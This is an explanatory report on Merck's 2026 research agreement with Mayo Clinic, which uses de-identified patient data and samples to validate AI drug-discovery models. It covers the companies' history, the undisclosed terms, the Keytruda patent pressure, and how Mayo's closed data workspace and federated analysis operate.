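# The Merck and Mayo Clinic partnership on AI drug discovery

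## What did Merck and Mayo Clinic agree to do?

On 18 February 2026, the American drug company Merck and the hospital group Mayo Clinic announced a research agreement. Merck gets access to Mayo Clinic's specialists, stored samples and patient data with identifying details removed. It wants to use them to check its AI models and to make better early choices about which drugs to develop. The work starts with inflammatory bowel disease, atopic dermatitis (the most common kind of eczema) and multiple sclerosis. Neither side has said what Merck is paying, how long the agreement will last or who will own the results.

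Merck here means Merck & Co. of Rahway, New Jersey, which is called MSD outside the United States and Canada. The German company Merck KGaA is separate. Merck is one of the world's largest drug makers and reported quarterly sales of $18.1 billion in *Our Q3 2026 financial results* (2026). Mayo Clinic, based in Rochester, Minnesota, is a nonprofit that treats patients, trains doctors and does medical research. Its data and technology arm, Mayo Clinic Platform, gives outside organisations controlled access to data from Mayo's own hospitals and from partner hospitals, some of them abroad.

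Merck and Mayo Clinic's collaborations date to the 1940s, according to Healthcare Brew's *Merck and Mayo Clinic team up on AI-driven drug discovery*. The article doesn't name any early projects, but the one from the 1940s is almost certainly cortisone. In the 1930s, the Mayo biochemist Edward Kendall had isolated a series of adrenal hormones, including compound E, later named cortisone. During the war, Merck and Mayo both joined a government research programme on these hormones, which had become a higher priority because of rumours of Nazi super-soldiers, according to the history site Points. Mayo Clinic's *Discovery of Cortisone* says that the Merck chemist Lewis Sarett spent three months in Kendall's laboratory in 1943. The National Inventors Hall of Fame credits Sarett with making the first synthetic cortisone at Merck the following year.

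Merck did not have enough compound E for a trial until 1948, because making it took 37 steps, according to The Rheumatologist. On 4 September that year, the Mayo rheumatologist Philip Hench wrote to Merck asking to try it on a patient, and Merck sent five grams. The patient, a 29-year-old woman with severe rheumatoid arthritis, had her first dose on 21 September. According to Mayo Clinic (2022), few of her symptoms remained by the third day. Kendall and Hench shared the 1950 Nobel Prize with the Swiss chemist Tadeus Reichstein. The 2026 agreement resembles this earlier division of labour, in which Merck provided the substance and Mayo provided the patients.

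### From a target to an approved drug

Most drugs work by changing the behaviour of a target, a molecule in the body that is usually a protein. Target identification means finding a molecule whose alteration should change the course of a disease. This is difficult because a protein that is abundant in sick tissue may be a result of the illness rather than a cause, in which case blocking it does nothing for the patient.

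Once a team has chosen a target, it looks for a molecule that acts on that target, such as a small molecule or an antibody, and improves the candidate over many rounds. The team tests it in cells and animals to see whether it works as hoped and whether it is toxic. These steps, called preclinical work, usually take years, and most candidates never reach human trials.

Trials in people come in three phases. In Phase 1, researchers give the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, mainly to learn whether it is safe and what dose people tolerate. In Phase 2, they give it to perhaps a few hundred patients and get the first good evidence of whether it works. In Phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. A regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration then decides, largely on the Phase 3 results, whether the company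 may sell the drug. A programme's probability of success is the chance, at a given stage, that it will end in an approved medicine. Each phase tends to cost far more than the one before, so a company would much rather find out early that a programme is going to fail.

Tulisokibart, a drug Merck was already testing in people, has succeeded in trials for two diseases and failed in a third. It is an antibody against TL1A, a protein that helps drive inflammation. In its *Second-Quarter 2026 Sales and Earnings* (2026), Merck reported that the drug had met its main goal in a Phase 3 trial in ulcerative colitis, a form of inflammatory bowel disease. It had also succeeded in a Phase 2 trial in hidradenitis suppurativa, a painful skin disease, but had failed in another Phase 2 trial in people whose lungs were scarring because of systemic sclerosis.

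TL1A may still be the right target there despite the miss. Dean Li, who runs Merck's research laboratories, told analysts on an August call that he would look very carefully at the placebo group (Merck, 2026). If the patients on placebo did not get worse during the trial, he explained, the drug had little room to show a benefit. In that case, the problem would be which patients Merck had enrolled. Li also described an earlier-stage decision to go ahead in rheumatoid arthritis, which Merck based on biomarker data (measurable signs in the body) that pointed to TL1A and on animal models from which it could estimate how active the drug would be.

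Merck and Mayo don't define "early development decisions", but they seem to mean choices such as whether a target deserves a programme, which disease to try first, which patients to enrol, and when to stop. BioPharm International's *Merck–Mayo Clinic Partnership Aligns Clinical Data with AI Drug Discovery* (2026) defines the phrase as go/no-go decisions in preclinical work. The New Jersey business association NJBIA defines it more loosely as decisions about which treatments to develop. People in the industry often count Phase 1 and Phase 2 as early development too, and nothing in the announcement rules out that reading.

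### The announcement, read closely

Merck (2026) and Mayo Clinic published the same text, each on its own site, so the phrasing is presumably one that both sides went over with some care. Merck's access runs through Mayo Clinic Platform_Orchestrate, a programme for drug and device companies that Mayo launched in October 2025. The two organisations list what Merck gets from it:

- De-identified data, meaning patient data altered so that, by a legal standard, they no longer identify the person. The data are also multimodal, which means that they are of several kinds about the same patients: laboratory results, medical images, clinical notes, molecular measurements. For one person with bowel disease that could be ten years of blood tests, the pictures from each colonoscopy, what the doctor wrote down at the time, and a genome.
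- Registries and biorepositories. A registry is an organised record of patients with a particular condition, which doctors keep up over time. A biorepository is a store of patient samples, such as blood and tissue, kept for research. Samples are valuable because a laboratory can, in principle, measure things in them that nobody thought to measure when the patient was in the room.
- AI tools and analytics, along with "the ability to scale solutions". The second part is vague. It probably means that an analysis which works on one set of patients can run on many more.
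- Direct access to Mayo's clinical and scientific experts.

The data come from Mayo Clinic in the United States and from its international partners. Merck works with the data in what the two organisations call a secure environment.

Merck brings its own AI research. The announcement mentions foundation models, which are AI models trained on large, broad datasets and then adapted to particular tasks. Merck's are trained on biology and chemistry rather than mostly on text, as the models behind chatbots are. Healthcare Brew names TEDDY, which deals with gene activity, and KERMT, which Merck developed with the chip company Nvidia to discover small-molecule drugs. The announcement also mentions virtual cells, computer models meant to predict how a cell's state changes when a gene, drug or disease acts on it.

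Merck's chief executive, Robert Davis, said the aim was to use clinical data and AI early in research to get better at finding targets and eventually raise "the probability of success for our programs". Mayo Clinic's chief executive, Gianrico Farrugia, said the two were "poised to speed innovative breakthroughs to patients and redefine drug development", and that he looked forward to more cures and better outcomes worldwide. Davis's statement is more useful because it is easier to test than a claim about redefining drug development. The test is whether Merck's programmes reach approval more often than before, though it would take many programmes and many years to tell, and someone would have to separate the effect of Mayo's data from everything else Merck changed in the meantime.

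Three phrases in the announcement deserve more attention than they got in the press.

The two organisations wrote that Merck will use Mayo's data "to support validation of AI models". After engineers have trained a model by adjusting it to fit a set of data, they validate it by comparing its predictions with data it has not seen. Suppose a model predicts that blocking a certain protein would calm an inflamed gut. A researcher could check whether Mayo patients with a gene variant that weakens this protein had milder disease.

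Validation is the only use of the data with AI models that Merck and Mayo Clinic specified. They did not say that Merck would train models on it. BioPharm International also mentioned only validation, but Digital Watch's *AI in drug development drives breakthrough MSD–Mayo Clinic collaboration* describes using the data to "train and validate" models, and Applied Clinical Trials' *Merck, Mayo Clinic Link Clinical Data and AI* (2026) refers to "model development and validation". The difference matters because a company that trains a model on hospital data can keep using what the model learned from those patients after its access ends, whereas validation mostly shows how well the model works. Digital Watch and Applied Clinical Trials may still prove right, since the announcement also says Merck will integrate Mayo's genomic data into AI-enabled discovery, which could include training.

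The two organisations say the agreement joins Mayo's data to "Merck's ambition to harness AI-enabled virtual cell technologies". Merck can have that ambition without having a technology that works, but most of the coverage dropped the word. Pharmaceutical Technology wrote of "MSD's virtual cell technologies", and Becker's Hospital Review's *Mayo Clinic, Merck partner on AI-powered drug discovery* and TechTarget's *Merck, Mayo Clinic launch AI-driven drug discovery partnership* also treat virtual cells as something Merck already has and is now connecting to Mayo's platform. Readers of these accounts would think that the modelling problem is solved and only the data were missing. NJBIA, which is not a specialist outlet, kept "ambition".

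The two organisations call the partnership Mayo Clinic's "first strategic collaboration of this scale with a global biopharmaceutical company", meaning that Mayo had never done anything so large with any big drug company. TechTarget reported it as Mayo's first of this magnitude with Merck, which is a much smaller claim. Outsiders can't check the original claim because Merck and Mayo published no measure of scale, such as a sum of money or a number of patients. They could also exclude an earlier deal by saying it wasn't "strategic".

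### The terms nobody has published

The announcement doesn't mention any payment between Merck and Mayo, the length of the agreement, or any milestones, meaning agreed points at which one side must deliver or pay something. Merck and Mayo have not said how many patients' data Merck can use, either in total or for each of the first three diseases. They also haven't said who owns a discovery. If a Mayo gastroenterologist and a Merck modeller find a promising target together, outsiders can't tell who will hold the patent or collect any royalties.

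Greg Hersch, who heads enterprise strategy at Merck, and Maneesh Goyal, the chief operating officer of Mayo Clinic Platform, both told Healthcare Brew that their organisations were exploring similar partnerships with others. This suggests that neither has promised to work only with the other. They could still have agreed to a narrower restriction. For instance, Mayo could have agreed not to offer the same multiple sclerosis data to a competitor of Merck for some years.

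Companies often keep such terms private, and the silence is no sign of anything improper. It isn't a fixed habit of Merck's, though, because terms of other recent Merck deals did become public:

| Merck's partner | Term made public | The same term in the Mayo Clinic deal |
|---|---|---|
| Protillion, an AI drug-design company | Worth up to $510 million | Not disclosed |
| Turbine, which simulates cancer cells | One year at first, with an option for Merck to extend | Not disclosed |
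| Isomorphic Labs, an AI drug-design company | Merck develops, makes and sells any resulting products | Not disclosed |

The Protillion figure comes from *Merck inks $510M biobucks data generation partnership with Protillion* (Maddox, 2026). "Biobucks" is trade slang for a headline total that includes payments due only if the work succeeds, so the sum Merck is certain to pay may be far smaller. A small company also has its own reasons to advertise a large figure. The Turbine term comes from an announcement on MSD's own site, and the division of work with Isomorphic Labs, announced in November 2026, comes from Morningstar's *Merck, Isomorphic Labs Enter Strategic Research Collaboration* (2026). These deals are with technology companies rather than a hospital, so they are only partly comparable to the Mayo Clinic agreement.

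Merck has told investors almost nothing more about the agreement. In his prepared remarks on 30 April 2026, published in *First-Quarter 2026 Sales and Earnings* (2026), Davis gave it part of one sentence, after a new partnership with Google Cloud and an expanded one with Tempus AI, which works with Merck on cancer. He said the Mayo deal would let Merck use Mayo's "clinical insights and genomic data sets at scale". He described the Google partnership as "multi-year" but gave no length or price for the Mayo agreement. He repeated the hope from February that Merck's experimental drugs would move faster and be more likely to reach patients, but this time he was speaking of all three deals together.

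On Merck's quarterly call on 4 August, neither the executives nor the analysts mentioned Mayo Clinic. They talked about a new cholesterol pill, tulisokibart, cancer drugs and the company's earnings after 2028.

That lack of interest is understandable. Davis told analysts in April that Merck prefers acquisitions of $1 billion to $15 billion, according to the transcript from Merck (2026). US securities rules require a company to publish a contract only if it is material to the company's business, and a data agreement could bring a hospital substantial revenue while being far too small to be material for Merck. Investors also want to hear about trial results, which a project at this stage doesn't have.

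### Since the announcement

Between February and early December 2026, neither organisation appears to have announced any result from the collaboration. There seems to be no scientific paper from it, and no drug programme that Merck credits to it. There is no sign that they have extended it to more diseases, although the word "initially" in the announcement allows for this.

Ten months is too short to develop a drug. Even if Merck had found an excellent new target in Mayo's data in the first week, it would most likely still be looking for a molecule that acts on it. Checking an AI model against existing patient data can take months rather than years, so a first validation paper by now would have been quick but possible. But drug companies often keep such work private, especially when it points to a target that competitors might want, so the lack of a paper is weak evidence about how the partnership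 is going.

Both partners have continued to make deals with others, as Hersch and Goyal had said they might. Merck signed with Protillion in June and Isomorphic Labs in November. In September, Mayo Clinic and the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher said they would set up a company called Precure to generate population-scale molecular data for developing diagnostic tests and treatments (Taylor, 2026, *Mayo Clinic, Thermo Fisher partner to create biomedical database*).

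## Why did Merck and Mayo Clinic each want the deal?

Merck gets almost half its sales from one cancer drug, Keytruda, whose main US patent expires in 2028. It needs new drugs, although the research covered by the Mayo agreement is at far too early a stage to produce a replacement in time. Mayo Clinic has built a business that sells outside organisations access to health data, and it needs customers like large drug companies.

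### Keytruda's last protected years

Keytruda is an antibody that blocks PD-1, a protein that restrains immune cells. Some tumours activate PD-1, which stops immune cells from attacking them. Doctors use Keytruda against more than a dozen kinds of cancer. It brought in 49% of Merck's sales in 2025 ($31.68 billion of $65.01 billion), up from 42% in 2023, according to Merck's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to US securities regulators. Sales of Merck's second-biggest product, the HPV vaccine Gardasil, fell from $8.6 billion in 2024 to $5.2 billion in 2025.

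While a drug's patents last, competitors can't sell copies of it. Merck's key patents on Keytruda expire in 2028 in the United States and China, in 2031 in the largest EU markets, and in 2032 or 2033 in Japan. Two more US patents run until 2029, but Merck expects litigation over them. Competitors are preparing biosimilars, which are near-copies of drugs made in living cells. Bilodeau (2026) reported in *Keytruda biosimilars are coming* that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted an application for one in October and could approve it as early as the third quarter of 2027. About a dozen others are in development. Merck's patents could still block the sale of a biosimilar after the FDA approves it.

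Sales of Keytruda, which is made in living cells, may fall more slowly than the term "patent cliff" suggests. Small-molecule drugs typically lose 90% of their market share within months of patent expiry, while drugs made in living cells lose 30% to 70% in the first year, according to DIA Global Forum's *Biosimilar Patents, Policy, Practice, and Promotion*. Copies of these drugs, called biosimilars, are harder to make, and doctors and insurers adopt them more slowly. Bilodeau also describes deals between the makers of established drugs and pharmacy benefit managers, who negotiate drug coverage for US insurers. These deals can give the managers a financial reason to favour the original over a cheaper copy.

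Merck is also moving patients to Keytruda Qlex, a version that a nurse can inject under the skin instead of giving through a drip. Qlex's main US patent lasts until 2043. EconoTimes' *Merck Raises 2026 Earnings Outlook After Keytruda Qlex Sales Beat Estimates* (2026) reported that Qlex brought in $830 million in the third quarter of 2026. That is less than a tenth of Keytruda's $8.6 billion for the quarter. BioSpace's *Merck’s Keytruda Likely Has a Few Extra Years of Dominance* reported that analysts at Guggenheim Securities expect Qlex to soften the decline.

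Even if Merck wins in court and keeps copies of Keytruda off the US market until late 2029, it will probably have to accept a lower price before then. Under a 2022 law, the US government can set what Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, pays for certain drugs. Merck expects the government to select Keytruda in 2027 and the new price to apply from 1 January 2029. It told investors that US sales would "decline materially" after that.

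El Español's *MSD compensará la pérdida de patente de Keytruda duplicando su 'pipeline'* (2026) gives a forecast that Keytruda's sales will have fallen 57% by 2032. That would be a loss of about $18 billion a year from 2025 sales, or about $20 billion from the $35 billion peak that Merck expects in 2028. Other companies also face patent losses, but Mukherjee (2026), in *Pharma’s $500B patent problem will come in waves*, ranked Merck as the most exposed in the near term.

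### Why the Mayo deal can't fill the gap in time

Any drug that comes out of the Mayo agreement has to go through preclinical work and three phases of human trials. The FDA would then have up to 60 days to decide whether the application was complete enough to review, and it aims to finish a standard review ten months after that. The whole process commonly takes more than a decade. A drug that began with Mayo's data in 2026 and passed every stage would therefore probably reach patients in the second half of the 2030s.

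Merck is trying to fill the nearer gap mostly by buying companies whose drugs are in late trials or already on sale. In 2021, it paid $11.5 billion for Acceleron, which was developing Winrevair, a drug for high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs. Winrevair has been on sale since 2024 and earned $1.4 billion in 2025. That year, Merck also agreed to pay about $10 billion each for Verona Pharma, which sells a drug for chronic lung disease, and Cidara Therapeutics, which was developing a flu antiviral.

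Merck estimates that these purchases and its own late-stage drugs could bring in $70 billion or more in annual sales by the mid-2030s, twice Keytruda's expected peak, according to Fierce Pharma's *Merck, lining up post-Keytruda future, touts $70B+ in annual opportunities*. Some of these products will probably disappoint. Cancer, heart and metabolic disease, and infectious disease account for about $60 billion of the estimate. Sales of drugs for immune disorders such as those in the Mayo agreement would be part of the remaining $10 billion or so, along with all the other new products.

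The Mayo deal could matter more after that. The drugs Merck is counting on to succeed Keytruda will also lose their protection. Winrevair's US data exclusivity, a legal protection separate from its patents, ends in 2036. The key US patent on Verona's lung drug expires in 2035, even with an extension Merck has applied for, and Merck expects the key one on tulisokibart to expire in 2040. A medicine based on a target Merck finds this year could arrive as the company is looking for replacements again.

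Merck could also benefit sooner by making better decisions about drugs it already has. If Mayo's records showed that a drug's target mattered in only some patients with a disease, Merck could enrol only those patients and avoid a large trial that was likely to fail. Cancelling a doomed programme before Phase 3 would save money in the years when Keytruda's sales are falling. But it wouldn't add sales, and the savings are small beside a loss of $18 billion a year.

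The expiry of Keytruda's patents only partly explains the Mayo agreement, though it explains the $10 billion acquisitions much better. A company with no patent problem would still want to know earlier which of its programmes will fail. According to its annual report, Merck's research model is meant to raise the probability of success by concentrating on its best candidates. The Mayo agreement fits that policy, which Merck would presumably want to follow regardless of when Keytruda's patents expired.

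### Merck's other AI and data deals

Mayo Clinic was one of several partners that Merck signed up in 2026 to supply data, computing or designs for new molecules. These are the main ones:

| Partner | Month in 2026 | What the partner supplies | Financial terms made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayo Clinic | February | Patient data, samples and medical experts | None |
| Tempus AI | March | Data and AI for finding biomarkers, mainly in cancer | Multi-year; no sum in the table's sources |
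| Google Cloud | April | Computing, AI software and engineers | Up to $1 billion over a decade or more |
| Protillion | June | New experimental data and AI drug design | Up to $510 million |
| Isomorphic Labs | November | Molecule designs for one cancer target | Upfront payment of undisclosed size, then milestone payments and royalties |

The Google agreement is the broadest. Buntz (2026) reported in *Merck’s $1 billion Google pact to provide backbone for AI projects* that Google's engineers will work alongside Merck's teams on research, dealings with regulators, manufacturing and sales. Some of this could help before 2028. In 2025, Merck said that an internal AI system had cut the time for a first draft of a clinical study report from two or three weeks to three or four days. Companies write these reports when a trial ends, so faster drafts can help them apply sooner for approval of drugs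 that have already succeeded in trials.

Merck's other agreements concern narrower parts of drug discovery. Isomorphic Labs designs small molecules to act on targets Merck has already chosen. Merck supplies the datasets for that work, according to Morningstar, but receives data under the Mayo agreement. Tempus helps with biomarkers, which can show which patients are likely to respond to a drug, and the two companies left open the option of extending that work beyond cancer. In January, Merck also joined Illumina's Billion Cell Atlas, which measures how cells respond to deliberate changes. Mayo's contribution differs from these because it includes long medical histories, which can show what happened to people with a disease over many years.

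Google's $1 billion and Protillion's $510 million are both maximums. Spread evenly over ten years, Google's sum would be $100 million a year, or about 0.15% of Merck's 2025 sales. Neither figure is a good guide to Mayo's undisclosed fee, because a hospital that provides access to records has different costs from a cloud company or a drug designer.

Some of Merck's rivals have put more emphasis on computing. In January 2026, Eli Lilly and Nvidia announced a joint drug discovery laboratory, with up to $1 billion for staff and computing over five years. Merck's agreement with Google has the same maximum but runs about twice as long, and it covers Merck's whole business rather than drug discovery alone. Lilly made its commitment while sales of its diabetes and weight-loss drugs were growing fast, which is another reason to doubt that patent expiry alone explains the industry's spending on AI.

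### How Mayo's data became a business

Maneesh Goyal of Mayo Clinic Platform told Healthcare Brew that Mayo's chief executive, Gianrico Farrugia, had the idea for the platform after looking at how other industries use "shared resources, collaborative models, modular thinking". Goyal said healthcare had mostly resisted this because of its "proprietary contracts, proprietary data sources, proprietary everything".

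Under the older approach, a drug company that wants hospital data negotiates a contract for one project. The hospital's staff find the relevant records, remove identifying details and prepare a dataset, then the process starts again with the next company. With a platform, the hospital prepares the data once and sells access many times, typically by subscription. Preparing the data is expensive, but serving each additional subscriber costs relatively little. The platform also becomes more useful as other hospitals join, because researchers can study more patients and check whether a finding from Minnesota holds elsewhere.

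Subscribers pay in large part for the work of preparing the data. Hospitals may record the same blood test under different names or in different units, and a doctor may mention an important symptom only in a written note. Greg Hersch of Merck told Healthcare Brew that data like Mayo's were hard to find elsewhere, "at least in a really clean and highly curated way". To assemble a similar dataset from many hospitals, Merck would have to negotiate with each one and clean the data itself.

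A hypothetical fee of $50 million a year would be less than 0.1% of Merck's sales, but it could pay for a lot of medical research at Mayo. Some people object to hospitals earning any money from patients' records. Mayo may also have wanted a customer as well known as Merck. It had launched Orchestrate only four months before the announcement, and a well-known first customer makes it easier to attract others.

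Mayo has since made agreements that go beyond selling access to existing records. Taylor reported in September that Precure, the company Mayo is setting up with Thermo Fisher, will generate new molecular data on a large scale, which hospital records may lack. Doctors order the tests they need to treat a patient, so a record may contain hundreds of routine blood results but no measurement of the proteins or genes that a drug researcher cares about. Precure could give Mayo more to offer drug companies, though Mayo hasn't said that Merck will get its data.

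In October, Mayo also agreed to work with Transcripta Bio on treatments for ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, according to Pharmaceutical Business Review's *Transcripta Bio, Mayo Clinic join force on ALS therapies*. Like the Merck partnership, this one involves work on treatments for a particular disease.

### Can Merck's competitors use the same data?

Hersch and Goyal are open to other partners, but Merck or Mayo could still have promised to work exclusively with the other on one of the three diseases. Merck evidently made no such promise for inflammatory bowel disease, because in March it signed a deal with Quotient Therapeutics to look for targets in that disease.

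The evidence about Mayo is weaker, since ALS isn't one of the three diseases and Precure will produce new data. If Mayo signed an agreement with another large drug company on one of the three, that would show that Merck has no exclusive rights for that disease. The lack of such an agreement so far is little evidence that Merck has them, because few companies sign deals of this size and Mayo may be negotiating in private.

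In 2018, GSK invested $300 million in the consumer genetics company 23andMe and became its exclusive partner for finding drug targets. A similar exclusive deal would be costly for Mayo, because its platform makes money by serving many customers with the same data. Merck would probably have to pay enough to make up for the revenue Mayo lost by turning away other customers. Without exclusivity, a competitor could subscribe and find the same target, so Merck's advantage would have to come from its own models and experiments, or from finding the target first.

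## How does a drug company work with Mayo Clinic's patient data?

A drug company works with Mayo Clinic's data inside a computing environment that Mayo controls. The company's researchers run queries and models on de-identified records and take out only results that Mayo has checked. If the records lack a measurement the company needs, Mayo can recruit patients and collect new samples. Mayo has described these arrangements for its customers in general, but Merck's contract isn't public and may set different rules.

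### What the Platform holds

In February 2026, Mayo had about 100 petabytes of health records (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) and had de-identified about 28 petabytes, according to an interview with Maneesh Goyal of Mayo Clinic Platform in MedCity News' *COO of Mayo Clinic Platform Believes De-identified Data Leads to Loss*. The American Hospital Association's *Mayo Clinic Unveils Global Data and Insights Platform to Support Health Systems* gives a similar figure, 26 petabytes, for the data behind a Mayo product for other hospitals.

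Counts of records are a better guide than petabytes to how much a drug researcher can learn, because images take up far more space than text. A single CT scan can be larger than all the notes doctors have written about the patient. In February 2026, Mayo Clinic said the Platform covered more than 15.2 million patients at Mayo and Mercy, a group of 55 hospitals in the American Midwest. Their records include 3.2 billion laboratory results, 1.65 billion clinical notes, 12.6 billion images and 10.1 million pathology reports, in which a specialist describes a sample such as a piece of tissue.

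That works out to about 210 laboratory results, 110 notes and more than 800 images per patient, but only two pathology reports for every three patients. The image count is probably so high because Mayo counts each slice of a scan separately. The number of entries varies a lot between patients. Someone who came to Mayo once for a second opinion may have a handful, while a person with bowel disease who has gone there since childhood may have thousands.

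Mayo's own patients are probably about half of the 15.2 million. The most recent separate figures, from a list that Mayo Clinic Platform published in 2025, are these:

| Hospital or group | Country | Patients | Access for outside researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayo Clinic | United States | 7.3 million | Before 2026 |
| Mercy | United States | 6.5 million | By February 2026 |
| Einstein Hospital Israelita | Brazil | 2.9 million | By July 2026 |
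| Seoul National University Hospital | South Korea | 3.5 million | Expected during 2026 |
| University Health Network | Canada | 2.4 million | Expected during 2026 |
| Sheba Medical Center | Israel | 1.4 million | Expected during 2026 |
| SingHealth | Singapore | 6.7 million | Unclear |

In July 2026, Mayo Clinic said the network had eight members in seven countries but named only seven members, including Aga Khan University in Kenya. SingHealth wasn't among them, though adding it would bring the totals to eight members and seven countries.

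Merck seems to have started with data from American patients only. In February, when Merck and Mayo announced their agreement, Mayo said separately that data from partners other than Mercy would become available later in the year, and Einstein's followed in July. Merck would have had to wait until then to check a finding from Minnesota or Missouri against patients in São Paulo.

### What nference does

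Much of the software comes from nference, an AI company in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It was the Platform's first partner for data analysis, according to Health Data Management's *Mayo Clinic, nference partner on Clinical Data Analytics Platform*. Mayo announced in 2022, in *Mayo, nference expand relationship to increase access to data-derived insights*, that nference would build and support a Mayo-branded version of its nSights product. Researchers use this version, called Discover, to find and analyse records. Orchestrate adds samples, laboratory work and Mayo's specialists. When Mayo launched Orchestrate, it described the programme's clinical data as "powered by nference".

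nference also works with other hospitals. In September 2026, nference (2026) announced a long-term partnership with Rush University System for Health in Chicago. The company advertises data from more than 40 million "patient journeys", which is not a count of Mayo's patients or even of the Mayo network's. The hospitals don't have to send their records to nference's offices. It sets up a secure environment inside each hospital that takes part, according to *Weight-loss dynamics with tirzepatide versus semaglutide*, a study that used its software.

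### Inside the closed workspace

According to Mayo Clinic Platform, a company that wants to join Orchestrate first discusses with Mayo whether its project suits Mayo's expertise. The two sides then design the research, sign a contract and set up the company's access. A Mayo task force called One Table reviewed requests for data and reported to the board of governors, according to the National Academy of Medicine's *Case Study* (2022).

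Mayo keeps two copies of its records on Google's cloud. One identifies patients and is for Mayo's own use. Outside companies can work only with the other, which is de-identified. The National Academy of Medicine compares the arrangement to a rented storage unit in a warehouse that Google owns, with Mayo holding the only key.

Suppose a company wants to know whether people with bowel disease who take a certain drug need surgery less often. The work would go roughly like this:

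1. The researchers choose their patients. Mayo's Cohort Visualizer lets them do this by diagnosis, test or treatment without writing code, and another tool shows which table holds each kind of information.
2. They open a workspace, where they can write programs in Python or R, two common languages for data analysis. If they want to use the company's own code, Mayo reviews and approves it first.
3. They run the analysis on Mayo's computers. They can't copy the records to their own.
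4. They ask to take out the result. Mayo checks that it combines enough patients and releases it in a format that Mayo controls.

The rules on code and results come from Mayo Clinic Platform's *Data Behind Glass*, a 2023 paper on how it protects data. The description of the tools comes from *Launching Insights* (2025), in which Yu, Hu and colleagues tried them in four projects. In one, they trained a neural network to predict, up to five years ahead, which patients with mild memory and thinking problems would develop Alzheimer's disease. In another, they predicted heart attacks and similar events after liver transplants. They wrote that their transplant model did better than their earlier ones but gave no figures.

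Yu and colleagues all worked at Mayo, and several, including Goyal, helped run the Platform. Their paper is decent evidence that a team can do serious research in the workspace, but weaker evidence that a newcomer from a drug company would find it easy. They used only structured data, meaning entries in fixed fields such as diagnosis codes and prescriptions, and left the notes, images and molecular data, which Merck particularly wants, for later work.

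Mayo has given conflicting accounts of whether a company's researchers can look at a single patient's record. In 2023, Mayo Clinic Platform wrote that customers could view individual de-identified records as long as they didn't remove them. But Goyal told MedCity News that "no individual patient record is visible". Mayo may have tightened the rule since 2023, or Goyal may have meant records that identify a person. Either way, the company's programs have to process individual records, because a model can't learn from a table of totals. But under a strict reading of Goyal's statement, a researcher whose model fails on 50 patients couldn't read their notes to find out why.

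It is also unclear whether a company can bring in its own data. The National Academy of Medicine wrote in 2022 that collaborators could link their data to Mayo's. A year later, Mayo Clinic Platform prohibited customers from importing data or mixing Mayo's data with other data. That rule would hinder Merck, which wants to connect patient records with its research on cells. Merck could partly get around the rule by training a model on its own cell data and then bringing the model to Mayo.

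*Data Behind Glass* describes how Mayo can validate such a model without showing the company its patient records or seeing the model itself. The two sides encrypt the parts needed for the test and exchange them. In some cases, the company sends Mayo an encrypted copy of the whole model. Mayo tests it, sends back a report on its performance and deletes the copy.

It is less clear how these rules apply to training AI models. The National Academy of Medicine wrote that outsiders could leave with a "finished algorithm", which suggests that a company could keep a model it had trained on Mayo's patient data. *Data Behind Glass* says customers can train models but mentions exporting only combined results.

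### Asking several hospitals at once

Mayo Clinic Platform says that data from Mayo's partners never leave the partners' own systems. A company can study patients at several hospitals through federated analysis, which runs the same query on each hospital's data and returns one combined answer.

For example, a company might ask how many patients with a certain disease responded to a drug. The software counts them separately at three hospitals and adds up the results:

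| | Patients who took the drug | Patients who responded |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 100 | 30 |
| Hospital B | 150 | 45 |
| Hospital C | 50 | 10 |
| What the company receives | 300 | 85 |

The company learns only that 85 of 300 patients responded, or about 28%. It doesn't learn who they were, or that the response rate was 30% at hospitals A and B but only 20% at hospital C. That difference could be an important clue, since it might mean that hospital C's patients were sicker or its doctors used a lower dose.

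The company could ask for the same count broken down by dose or severity, but only until the groups became too small. A total for a group of two patients reveals a good deal about each of them. TriNetX, another federated network of hospitals, hides or blurs small counts for this reason, according to *Effectiveness and safety of cefazolin vs antistaphylococcal penicillins for methicillin-susceptible Staphylococcus aureus*. Mayo also sets a minimum for results that leave its system but doesn't give the number in *Data Behind Glass*. These limits matter most for rare diseases and for unusual patients with common diseases, who are often the people drug researchers most want to study.

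Training a model across hospitals takes more steps. *Exploring a Federated Approach to Data Management*, by Halamka, Cerrato and Krakowski, describes Mayo's approach for its network. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own patients' data, then sends the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, to a central computer. The computer combines the weights into a new version of the model, and the process can repeat many times.

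A common way to combine the weights is to average them, giving more influence to hospitals with more patients. Imagine a model with a single weight, the predicted chance that a patient will respond to the drug. Hospitals A and B would each arrive at 0.30 and hospital C at 0.20. The central computer would then calculate:

(100 × 0.30 + 150 × 0.30 + 50 × 0.20) ÷ 300 = 0.283

This is the same as 85 out of 300, so the simple model comes out the same even though the records stay where they are. Real models can have millions of weights that affect one another, and averaging three such models usually gives a somewhat different result from training one on all 300 patients. Repeating the process reduces the difference, but it can remain large if the hospitals treat very different kinds of patients.

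The company also receives a trained model instead of a table of counts. It is much harder to check that a model is safe to release, because a large model's weights can retain traces of individual records, whereas a count such as 85 of 300 reveals very little about any one person.

Mayo's staff sometimes use "federated learning" more loosely. According to the National Academy of Medicine, they also use it to mean letting outsiders bring their algorithms to Mayo's own de-identified copy of its patient data. In that case, there may be only one hospital involved and so nothing to combine.

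### Turning hospital records into research data

A federated query works only if every hospital records the data in the same form. Suppose two patients have the same level of C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation. One hospital records "CRP 12", in milligrams per litre, and another records "C-reactive protein 1.2", in milligrams per decilitre. A search for results above 10 would find the first patient and miss the second.

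A common data format solves this by fixing which tables a hospital uses, what goes in them and which codes stand for each test, diagnosis and drug. One of the most widely used is OMOP (Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership). Under OMOP, both hospitals would file the blood test under the same code and state its unit in a standard way. Converting the records is a lot of work for each hospital, but researchers can then use the same program at all of them. *HEalth Data Research OMOP Network (HERON‐UK)* (Campanile, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a British network that covers 57 million people through seven data partners.

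Mayo added a version of OMOP for cancer to Orchestrate a week before the Merck announcement, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Mayo Clinic Platform’s Federated Data Network Using OMOP Oncology Model* (2026). The cancer version gives researchers standard entries for a tumour's features and stage, the patient's treatments and what happened afterwards. None of the three diseases in the Merck agreement is a cancer, so this addition doesn't directly help with them. Mayo requires all its partners to follow an agreed data standard, but *Data Behind Glass* doesn't name it.

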